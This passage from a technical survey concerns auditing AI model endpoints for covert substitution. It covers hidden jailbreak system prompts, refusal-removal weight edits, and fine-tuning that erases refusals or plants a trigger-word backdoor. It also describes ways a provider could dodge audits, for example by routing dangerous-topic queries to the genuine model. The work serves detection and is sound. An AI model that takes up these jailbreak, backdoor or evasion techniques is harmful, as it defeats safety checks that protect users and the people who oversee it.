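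The most useful open question is how small a change in the output the tests could still detect, and scores this close to the maximum don't answer it. Zhu and colleagues didn't try a short or subtle prompt. They also measured only whether the output changed, and didn't report whether the two models became willing to answer dangerous requests. A prompt that failed as a jailbreak could still be easy to detect if it made the model adopt the character's voice.

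The experiment also did not include a provider who adds the jailbreak prompt only to requests on certain topics. An audit that uses only everyday questions could miss this.

### Shorter and subtler prompts

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) introduced Prompt Detective, a test for whether a service is using a particular system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapted it to detect a provider who secretly steers a model's political or religious views. The auditor asks the same questions several times both before and after a suspected change. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the "before" lists and the "after" lists separately, then measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. Finally, the auditor uses a permutation test, as with MMD, to check whether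 the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The prompt changes in these experiments were much smaller than an elaborate jailbreak. In one example, the original prompt was a single line telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the altered version added one sentence giving it Christian beliefs. Other prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief. The test questions for those prompts were about politics in general and never named the theory. Another experiment altered the long system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4.

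| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o-mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy belief | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
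| Religious belief, long prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Across all seven rows, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons. The test can therefore detect a hidden prompt even when it is short and plain. The models here were also much more capable than the two in the jailbreak experiment. All 37 Grok detections involve the same altered prompt, so that result is narrower than it appears.

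These auditors, however, knew which subject the provider might have tampered with, and they had GPT-4o write questions about it. That helps because an added sentence about religion should affect answers about religion far more than answers about spreadsheets. Someone looking for a hidden jailbreak with everyday questions wouldn't have this advantage. The method also needs a batch of answers from before the change, so it would miss a prompt that the provider had used from the start, unless the auditor could generate the comparison answers with a local copy of an open-weight model.

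Evidence from general questions is less encouraging. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier, RUT detected a difference in only eight of fifteen cases when harmless system prompts of up to about 50 tokens were added. A jailbreak of similar length and equally plain style might go undetected about as often, although nobody has tested this directly.

How much a prompt matters also depends on the question. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 288,000 answers from four commercial models on eight standard question sets. They wrote three system prompts for each set: an original, a paraphrase of it, and a prompt for a different task in the same field. On average, the choice of prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in how similar the answers were. The figure was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, which a model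 can work through in many styles, and 1.7% for MMLU, a general-knowledge test where most questions have one accepted answer.

An auditor can make a hidden prompt easier to detect by asking questions whose answers depend heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues selected MMLU questions on which the original and the unrelated prompt had produced very different answers, their detection method's ROC AUC rose from 0.878 to 0.980 on held-out questions. To look for jailbreaks, an auditor could run the local copy with and without several known jailbreak prompts and keep the everyday questions whose answers change most. Zhu and colleagues didn't select their WildChat questions this way, so a selected set might detect prompts that change the output less, on the same budget. It would work best against prompts similar to those the auditor had tried.

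### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

If a jailbreak prompt made a model noticeably less accurate, an auditor could detect it by testing the endpoint's accuracy. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of accuracy from eight kinds of jailbreak. Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions instead. For example, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a system prompt telling it not to answer mathematics questions, and it refused 99.6% of them. They then jailbroke the model and compared its accuracy with the original model's. They counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so leftover refusals didn't affect the result.

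The most damaging attack reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91%, but a plain instruction added to the system prompt did not reduce its accuracy on either mathematics or biology. Of the eight attacks, that instruction is the closest to a hidden jailbreak prompt, since it is extra text from whoever controls the system prompt and leaves the user's question intact. However, it only had to cancel another instruction in the same prompt, which is easier than overcoming refusals that the model learned in training, as a real jailbreak must.

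Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five newer, safety-trained Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when set to reason at maximum length. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the question itself, which a provider has no need to do. Those that relied on role-play or injected instructions reduced accuracy much less, by under 10% for every model from Sonnet 4 upwards. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses (rank correlation 0.69).

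The two studies differ on whether stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found similar losses for most attacks on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, while Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that losses clearly shrank from Haiku to Opus. They used different attacks and model families, so both may be right. More important for an auditor, both found that a capable model can lose little or no accuracy to a jailbreak that leaves the question readable. Neither study tested Dan or Evil-Bot on Mistral or Gemma, and the figures for Haiku suggest that small models may lose more.

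An exam is also inefficient for detecting small drops in accuracy. If the claimed model answers 94% of questions correctly and the jailbroken one 92%, an auditor would need about 1,000 questions to detect the drop with 80% power, even if the 94% were known exactly. In the invented example above, both answers recommend fried rice, so an examiner would mark both correct, although their log-rank scores differ widely.

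### Why a failed audit does not prove a jailbreak

A failed audit shows that the endpoint differs from the reference model, but not why. Zhu and colleagues define the alternative hypothesis as any observable deviation, whether from quantization, fine-tuning, an added prompt or another model. A prompt telling the model to talk like a pirate for a children's game would make the output distribution differ from the reference model's, much as the Evil-Bot prompt would. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that even typos in a system prompt can produce a detectable change.

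The size of the change does not indicate its purpose either. Chen and colleagues' method for recognising stolen system prompts had an ROC AUC of 0.978 on one task, where the answers are short labels with a fixed structure. Adding a harmless sentence to the stolen prompt, asking for a formal academic tone, reduced this to 0.547, barely better than guessing. The stolen prompt's answers became about as different from the original's as those of an unrelated prompt. The same sentence had almost no effect on the general-knowledge questions, where the ROC AUC went from 0.855 to 0.863.

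Testing features of the text separately can show an auditor how the answers changed, for example that they became ruder. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing batches of answers on measures such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test for each. The method is meant to catch injected instructions that shift the overall mood of a model's answers while each answer still looks normal by itself. The result doesn't identify the cause, since ruder answers could come from a jailbreak character, a deliberately rude chatbot or further training.

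To narrow down the cause, an auditor needs other evidence. One option is to ask questions that the claimed model refuses and count the refusals. A sharp fall in refusals would show that the safety behaviour has gone, but refusal removal would cause the same fall without a hidden prompt.

An auditor with a local copy of the model can also test whether the provider is using a known jailbreak prompt. They put the prompt in front of each question, generate new reference answers and rank the endpoint's existing answers against them. If the provider is using exactly that prompt on every request, the ranks should become evenly distributed. Each guess requires another 10,000 local responses but no further calls to the endpoint. The guess has to be nearly exact, since a few different words may be enough for the test to reject equality again.

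Comparing meanings can identify a prompt even when its wording has changed. When Chen and colleagues had another model completely rewrite the stolen prompt, their method still recognised it with an ROC AUC of at least 0.889 on six sets of questions, using the same Claude model on both sides of the comparison. A similar comparison could show that an endpoint behaves more like a model with a Dan-style prompt than like one with an ordinary persona, even if the auditor doesn't have the provider's exact wording.

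The hidden prompt itself would be the most direct evidence. Chen and colleagues cite studies that extracted system prompts from commercial services with success rates above 80%. Extraction would identify the cause, which comparing answers cannot do, but it requires unusual queries that a provider could recognise and block. An auditor who wants to stay unnoticed would therefore do better to run the statistical test first and attempt extraction only if the endpoint fails.

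## How does removing refusals from the weights change the output, and would audits detect it?

Removing refusals changes most answers to ordinary questions only slightly, but it turns many refusals into answers. An audit that uses everyday questions would therefore need many samples to detect a careful edit, while a handful of dangerous questions could expose it. Both conclusions are inferences from measurements of edited models. No published audit appears to have tested whether a model with its refusals removed can be detected from the text an API returns.

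### Why the edit mostly affects refusals

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In many chat models, the prompts the model refuses differ from those it answers mainly along one or a few directions in this space. Suppressing these directions makes refusals much less likely. Researchers still disagree about how many directions matter, and the number probably varies between models.

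The toy model from earlier shows why harmless answers barely change. On the lock-picking question, the logits for "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" were 2, 1 and 0. Suppose an edit lowers the logit for "Sorry" by 3 on every prompt. The probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.665 to 0.090, a KL divergence of about 1 nat. On a question about recipes, the logits might be −4, 2 and 1, so "Sorry" starts with a probability of only 0.002. The same edit then produces a divergence of only 0.004 nats, because the model would hardly ever have said "Sorry" anyway.

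Suppressing the refusal direction in real models has a similarly large effect on how often they answer harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested three models from different developers on 572 harmful questions in English. The original models answered between 0.4% and 9.6% of the questions, but answered roughly 90% or more with the refusal direction suppressed. The researchers intervened while the models were running and did not change the stored weights, so this is evidence about the mechanism rather than a test of edited weights.

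In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of three small models to remove refusals. The models refused 93–100% of 550 harmful questions before the edit and 14–21% after it. The models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points, too little for a short exam to detect.

The edit doesn't always work this well. Abu Shairah and colleagues also trained the models to explain the topic of a harmful question before refusing it, and these models still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after the edit. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, found that one edited copy of Gemma 4 31B refused 90.1% of harmful prompts, slightly more than the original's 89.3%. An audit that looks for missing refusals would pass such a copy, although its weights had changed.

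### How much do harmless answers change?

Young edited ten open-weight models in several ways and selected one result from each attempt, allowing only edits with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats on harmless prompts. This divergence was measured on only the first token of the answer and averaged over 100 prompts. The selected edits ranged from 0.018 to just under 0.1, with a median of about 0.07. When Young measured the finished models again, four exceeded the limit, each by less than 0.008.

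The upper end of that range reflects the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much removing refusals changes a model in general. An earlier paper without that limit, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), measured the same kind of first-token KL on eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found values from 0.043 to 1.646. If a provider serves a carelessly edited model, the change could therefore be much easier to detect than the 2026 figures suggest.

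A first token is also a small part of an answer, so a broader measure is useful. Young's 2026 study took the original models' answers to 350 other harmless prompts, including many that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and calculated how probable each token was under the edited version of the same model. The average drop in log-probability ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token, in answers that averaged roughly 280 to 410 tokens.

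For five of the models, the table shows the edited version with the fewest refusals. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts, and no person checked its labels.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | First-token KL, harmless prompts | Drop per token over whole harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 4.7% | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 0.08 | 0.060 |
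| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3% | 0.6% | 0.11 | 0.279 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 73.6% | 4.0% | 0.09 | 0.066 |

The Qwen2.5 copy is the most worrying for an auditor because it lost nearly all its refusals, yet on harmless prompts its first-token distribution had a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the original model's.

The last two columns measure different things, even though both are in nats. The whole-answer figure uses answers in which the original model always chose its most likely token, so it measures how the probabilities of those tokens changed and leaves out alternatives that may have become more likely. The slight change to the toy model described earlier had a KL of only 0.0006, but it lowered the log-probability of "Sorry" by 0.023, almost 40 times as much. Multiplying 0.048 by 340 tokens gives about 16 nats for a typical Qwen2.5 answer,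 but an auditor can't treat that total as a KL.

The whole-answer measure is still useful, because models whose whole answers moved further tended to lose more ability. Across 56 modified models, Young found a rank correlation of −0.48 between this measure and the change in average score on five tests of ability. For the first-token KL used for selection, the correlation was −0.03. This may be partly because the selection rule restricted the first-token values to a narrow range, which makes any relationship harder to see.

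A low first-token KL doesn't guarantee that a modified model has kept its abilities. One modified Gemma 4 31B had a first-token KL of about 0.06, well within the limit, yet its score on a programming test fell by 53 percentage points. An auditor who asked it to write code would notice the damage quickly. But most of the selected models lost little ability, and some scored slightly higher than their originals.

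A software setting can also shift the first token more than the edit does. Young's first re-measurement of five edited copies of Gemma 2 27B gave KL values of 0.40 to 0.49. The software had loaded the copies with a different attention setting from the original, which ignored a limit the model applies to some of its internal values. Correcting the setting, without changing the weights, lowered the KL to between 0.07 and 0.11. An honest provider who made this mistake with the original model could look more suspicious on harmless questions than one who had removed its refusals.

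### How many harmless questions would an audit need?

The KL divergence limits how quickly any test can accumulate evidence. Suppose an auditor knows the exact output distributions of both the claimed model and the substitute. For each answer, the auditor calculates log(P/Q), where P is the answer's probability under the claimed model and Q is its probability under the substitute, and adds up these values across questions. If the endpoint serves the claimed model, their average is the KL divergence of the claimed model relative to the substitute, the direction used in both of Young's studies.

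A standard result in statistics, Stein's lemma, describes what happens when the false-alarm rate is fixed and the number of samples n is large. The probability of missing the substitute then shrinks roughly as

miss probability ≈ e^(−n × KL)

To miss it only 5% of the time, or once in 20 audits, the auditor needs

n ≈ ln(20) / KL ≈ 3 / KL

This gives about 30 samples at a KL of 0.1, 300 at 0.01, and 150 at 0.02, the KL of the edited Qwen2.5 in the table.

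These numbers are optimistic because the formula leaves out a term that matters when the sample is small. If the edit makes many small changes to the probabilities, the sum of the log-ratios is close to a normal distribution. Keeping both false alarms and misses at 5% then takes about 5.4/KL samples:

| First-token KL | Rule of thumb, 3/KL | Allowing for 5% false alarms, 5.4/KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 54 |
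| 0.07 (median selected edit) | 43 | 77 |
| 0.02 | 150 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 540 |

If the provider uses the edited model for only 10% of requests, a KL divergence of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.001, and an audit would need 3,000 samples even by the rule of thumb.

All these figures use only the first token. An ideal test of whole answers would need fewer samples, but it's unclear how many fewer because Young's whole-answer measure isn't a KL divergence.

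An auditor could come fairly close to the ideal test if the substitute is a public model. People have already published refusal-removed copies of many open-weight models, and an auditor can run such a copy next to the original and compare the probabilities that the two assign to each returned answer. The auditor can't do this if the provider made a private edit. Young tested eight of the public copies. Four refused less often than Young's best version of the same original, and their drop per token was 0.085 to 0.151 nats, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's best versions. The copies that a provider could most easily obtain may therefore be somewhat easier to detect.

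General-purpose tests need more samples than the ideal test because they don't model the substitute's behavior and they discard information. For example, the rank-based test (RUT) of Zhu and colleagues reduces each answer to a single score.

Legitimate differences between providers also make substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* compared its method with adapted versions of RUT and the MMD test, using thresholds high enough to accept a range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests and a substitution rate of 10%, both adapted tests had zero power on short answers, even though the substitutes were separately released models rather than edited copies of the advertised one. The new method detected the same substitutes with a power of 0.33 in one case and 0.89 in the other.

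None of the six substitute models in that study had its refusals removed. An edited copy shares nearly all its weights with the original, so its answers to harmless questions probably differ less from the original's than another release's would. At a substitution rate of 10%, an audit using everyday questions would probably miss the edited copy. If the edited copy served every request, 100 questions might be enough to detect a crude edit but not a careful one.

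### Harmful questions as an audit

A question that the claimed model normally refuses is far more informative than a harmless one. Suppose the claimed model answers 5% of such questions and the substitute answers 95%, in line with the rates Wang, Wang and colleagues measured. Checking whether the endpoint answers or refuses then provides 2.65 nats of evidence per question, more than 25 times as much as the first token of a harmless answer at a KL of 0.1.

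An auditor could ask five different questions and flag the endpoint if it answers two or more. For an endpoint serving the advertised model, the probability of no answers is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, and the probability of exactly one is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 0.204. That leaves a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. The substitute would go undetected only if it refused at least four of the five questions, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

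If the substitute handles only 10% of requests, the endpoint answers each question with probability

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

and the chance of two or more answers out of five falls to about 15%. More questions restore the power:

| Harmful questions | Flag the endpoint at | False alarms | Power, every request substituted | Power, 10% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 answers | 2.3% | almost 100% | 15% |
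| 50 | 6 answers | 3.8% | almost 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 10 answers | 2.8% | almost 100% | 91% |

So an audit could detect the substitution with 100 harmful questions, whereas it would need thousands of first tokens from harmless answers. The calculation assumes that the provider substitutes the model on randomly chosen requests and that the outcomes are independent.

Real models' answer rates are closer together than 5% and 95%. In Young's 2026 study, the originals refused 56% to 90% of the harmful prompts, and the edited models refused 0.6% to 90%. On average, the originals answered about 20% and the edited models about 68%. At these average rates, an audit that flags any model answering at least two of five harmful prompts would wrongly flag an honest provider 26% of the time. Using ten prompts and a threshold of five answers would lower the false alarm rate to about 3% and detect an edited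 model about 94% of the time.

An auditor can improve on this by first asking the reference model the questions and keeping only those it consistently refuses. The language of the questions also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of their harmful questions in English but 82.9% of the same questions in Yoruba, so removing refusals would produce little measurable change in Yoruba.

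The auditor also needs a reliable way to recognise a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I cannot" is easy, but edited models often give an answer and add a warning later. In Young's study, the phrase search and the automatic judge disagreed by an average of 7 percentage points per edited model, even when the search covered only the first 100 tokens. Two language models used as judges agreed with each other much more closely. The auditor should apply the same method to the reference model's answers, since a judge that miscounts warnings might otherwise create a false difference between the models.

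The main weakness of this audit is that its questions are easy to recognise, especially if they come from public safety tests. A provider can send requests about dangerous topics to the genuine model and use the edited one for everything else. A separate safety filter could also hide the edit, even if the provider didn't intend to deceive anyone, by blocking the questions before they reach either model.

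A provider who removed the refusals to sell answers to dangerous questions has to use the edited model for those questions. To hide this, it would need to distinguish auditors from customers, perhaps by account. A provider who deployed the wrong model by mistake has no reason to hide it. In both cases, auditing through an ordinary-looking customer account with a few freshly written questions should work well.

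Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, may be a good compromise. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse these by mistake. Young found that such refusals fell significantly in 41 of 42 edited models, and the exception was the Gemma copy whose edit had failed. Each question would provide less evidence than a harmful one, because the original model already answers many of these harmless questions. But they look like normal traffic and don't require the auditor to request dangerous material.

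### What log-probabilities and weights could add

Where an endpoint returns log-probabilities, they would directly show small shifts in the first token's probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a model by sending each the single letter "x" ten times and asking for one token. They averaged the log-probability of every candidate token for each version and compared the averages with a permutation test.

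The log-probability test was tried on five small open-weight models with several kinds of change, including random noise and deleted weights, but not refusal removal. Across all the changes, it had an ROC AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test on returned text. The gap was widest for deleted weights. The log-probability test reached an ROC AUC of 0.9 when about one weight in a thousand was deleted, while the MMD test needed half of them to be deleted.

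This suggests that an edit can be detectable on a prompt unrelated to its purpose. Refusal removal alters first-token probabilities on harmless prompts, so the same test would probably detect many such edits, although deleting weights at random damages a model differently. The auditor would need a trustworthy earlier record from the endpoint, or a reference model running on very similar software. The test also needs log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

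An auditor with access to the weights could examine the refusal direction. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) used it to trace modified models to their originals. The paper compared the refusal directions of two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. Quantized copies scored 0.97 to 0.99 against their originals, and ordinary fine-tuned models scored 0.68 to 0.93. Two copies whose safety training had been broken scored about 0.5, so their origin was still recognisable but the refusal direction had clearly changed.

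This is the closest published experiment to an audit for refusal removal, but it covers only two copies with refusals removed, and other modifications can produce low scores too. For instance, a model trained to imitate a larger one scored 0.57 against a quantized copy of the Llama model it was based on. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a customer who receives only text doesn't have.

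## How does supervised fine-tuning change the output?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model more likely to give the answers in its training examples. Every prompt passes through the same weights, so the training also changes answers to prompts unlike the examples. Researchers have documented changes in style, fewer refusals and, after some harmful training, bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. On dangerous questions, the largest changes are usually in the first few tokens of the answer. Most audits use ordinary questions, and few studies have directly measured how fine-tuning changes the answers to those.

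### One training step

Each training example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, and training lowers the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss falls as those probabilities rise. At each step, the training software works out how L would respond to a small change in every trainable weight (the gradient) and moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces L fastest. The learning rate controls how far they move.

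The gradient for a logit is the token's current probability, minus 1 if the token is the one in the example. On the toy model's lock-picking question, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a training example answers "Sure", the gradients are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. Subtracting them from the logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, which raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.551 and lowers that of "Sorry" to 0.362.

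Training can't adjust the logits for one question alone, because the model computes them from weights that all questions share. Suppose that training changes only the final layer, which computes each token's logit by combining that token's weights with the prompt's activations. New weights for "Sure" then change its logit on every prompt whose activations overlap with the lock-picking question's. If the overlap is 0.3 for the recipe question from earlier, that question receives 30% of the change, and its logits go from −4, 2 and 1 to about −4.20, 2.23 and 0.97. The probability of "Sure" rises from 0.730 to 0.777, although the training example had nothing to do with food. The KL divergence is 0.006 nats, compared with 0.21 on the lock-picking question.

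Real training changes many layers at once, which makes the overlap harder to calculate, but training on a narrow subject still affects how a model processes unrelated prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' activations before and after such training and found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts.

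### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s × B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096, where r is the rank. The scaling factor s is fixed. At rank 64, LoRA trains 524,288 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million, or about 3%. B normally starts at zero, so the output is the same as the original model's until the first training step.

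A low rank limits how many independent ways the matrix can change, but not how far it can move in each. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite earlier experiments in which LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to make a model misbehave broadly. The scaling factor s and the learning rate also matter. Zhu and colleagues used rank 64 with a setting that gives s = 0.25 under the usual formula. Domingues and colleagues used rank 32, but their s was about 11.3 and their learning rate was ten times lower. An auditor who knew only the rank could therefore say little about how much the output had changed.

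### What determines the size of the shift

A few fine-tuning steps can change a model's behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful answers to harmful test questions rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

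More training doesn't always continue the trend. When the same researchers trained the model to write database queries, most of the increase in harmful answers came in the first ten steps. The harmful rate was 13.6% by then and only 14.9% after more than 600 steps. By contrast, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that, under three conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply it by 16. The theorem doesn't describe the rate of harmful answers, though, so the two results don't directly conflict.

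When Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 on ordinary instructions in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to the model's safety. The first few steps seem especially important. In separate runs, Qi, Panda and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which reduced the rate of harmful responses after training on database queries from 15.4% to 3.3%. The model learned the task equally well. The gradual start didn't help when the training examples were harmful, and the rate was still about 89%.

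Fine-tuning also changes a model less when the examples are close to what it would have written anyway. If the model already gives an example token a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that token's logit is only −0.01, compared with −0.99 at a probability of 0.01. Qi, Panda and colleagues used this to protect ordinary behaviour during extra safety training by mixing in everyday instructions paired with the original model's own answers. In a standard comparison of answer quality, the retrained model won 49.5% of the time, close to the original's 51.8%.

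### Style and length

Many chat models begin ordinary answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while training examples often start directly with the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that this mismatch produced large gradients on the first few tokens, even with harmless data. Training also teaches the model the format of the examples. When they fine-tuned a model to write database queries, its score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 14.9% to 99.1%. Part of that gain may come from better queries, but the model would also have scored badly before fine-tuning if it surrounded its queries with polite explanation.

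*EOPSA* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of how much of a shift is stylistic. It examined the tokens on which a safety-trained "teacher" version of a model differed most from a "student" version. Function words and other stylistic tokens made up 71.0% of these tokens, and words related to safety decisions made up the other 29.0%. The safety words accounted for 48.3% of the total KL divergence, so on average they diverged about 2.3 times as much as the stylistic tokens. The experiment used self-distillation, in which a model learns from another version of itself, so ordinary SFT may give different proportions.

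Changes in response length can also look like changes in behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave again. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. An auditor comparing a fine-tuned endpoint with its reference model could likewise mistake shorter answers for a change in values.

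### Loss of refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could remove its refusals. They also fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests for which GPT-4 rated the model's answer as harmful as possible.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
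|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The "before" figures differ because each training set came with its own system prompt. For Llama, training on the ten harmful examples took five steps, while one pass through Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples takes about 400. Harmful examples remove refusals much more efficiently, but training on harmless ones can also remove them by accident.

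Both models are now old, but later work has found the same effect in newer ones. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases after training on instruction-following and commonsense tasks. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning for one pass through the Dolly dataset substantially increased the harmfulness of three Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models.

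Benign fine-tuning doesn't always make a model much more likely to give harmful answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Gemma 1.1 7B on dialogue summaries, database queries and school mathematics, and its harmful rate rose only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. They used a quarter of the learning rate they had used for Llama 2, so the difference between the two results may not be due to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusals rose from 82% to 95% after benign LoRA training of a three-billion-parameter Llama. But when explicit harmful examples made up 5% of the training data, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time.

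The choice of harmless training examples also affects how vulnerable the model becomes to attacks. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) selected 100 benign examples whose gradients conflicted least with the model's safety training. In one setting, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Avoiding conflict reduced the damage, but most of it remained, which suggests that much of the loss comes from general drift in the weights.

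A provider can also train a model to hide the change. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three made-up words, along with 100 ordinary refusals. The model then gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test requests, but to 63.3% when the three words were added at the end. An auditor who didn't know the words would see the model refuse almost as often as normal.

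### Bad behaviour on unrelated subjects

Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The implied purpose of the examples seems to matter more than the code itself. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

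The same 2026 paper suggests that the effect spreads because narrow training strengthens a general "bad character" that the model can already produce, since this is an easy way to fit the examples. It found a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before any fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. When the researchers removed those directions from the activations throughout training, none were. Adding the directions to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

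Domingues and colleagues carried out one of the broadest tests so far, training eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data, and defined the shift for each behaviour as

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that every answer counted shows the behaviour. They also measured how often the answers were coherent. The table shows five of the models.

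| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −23.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | −0.1 points |

The two newest models changed least, but this may not mean that newer safety training is more robust. In Qwen3.8, LoRA modified the attention matrices in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited its effect. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its "bad" answers may be mistakes. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

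Small sets of questions can miss the change altogether. Many earlier studies measured emergent misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Rao and colleagues also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. A substitute trained on harmful examples may therefore misbehave widely, only in certain areas, or hardly at all.

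### The first few tokens

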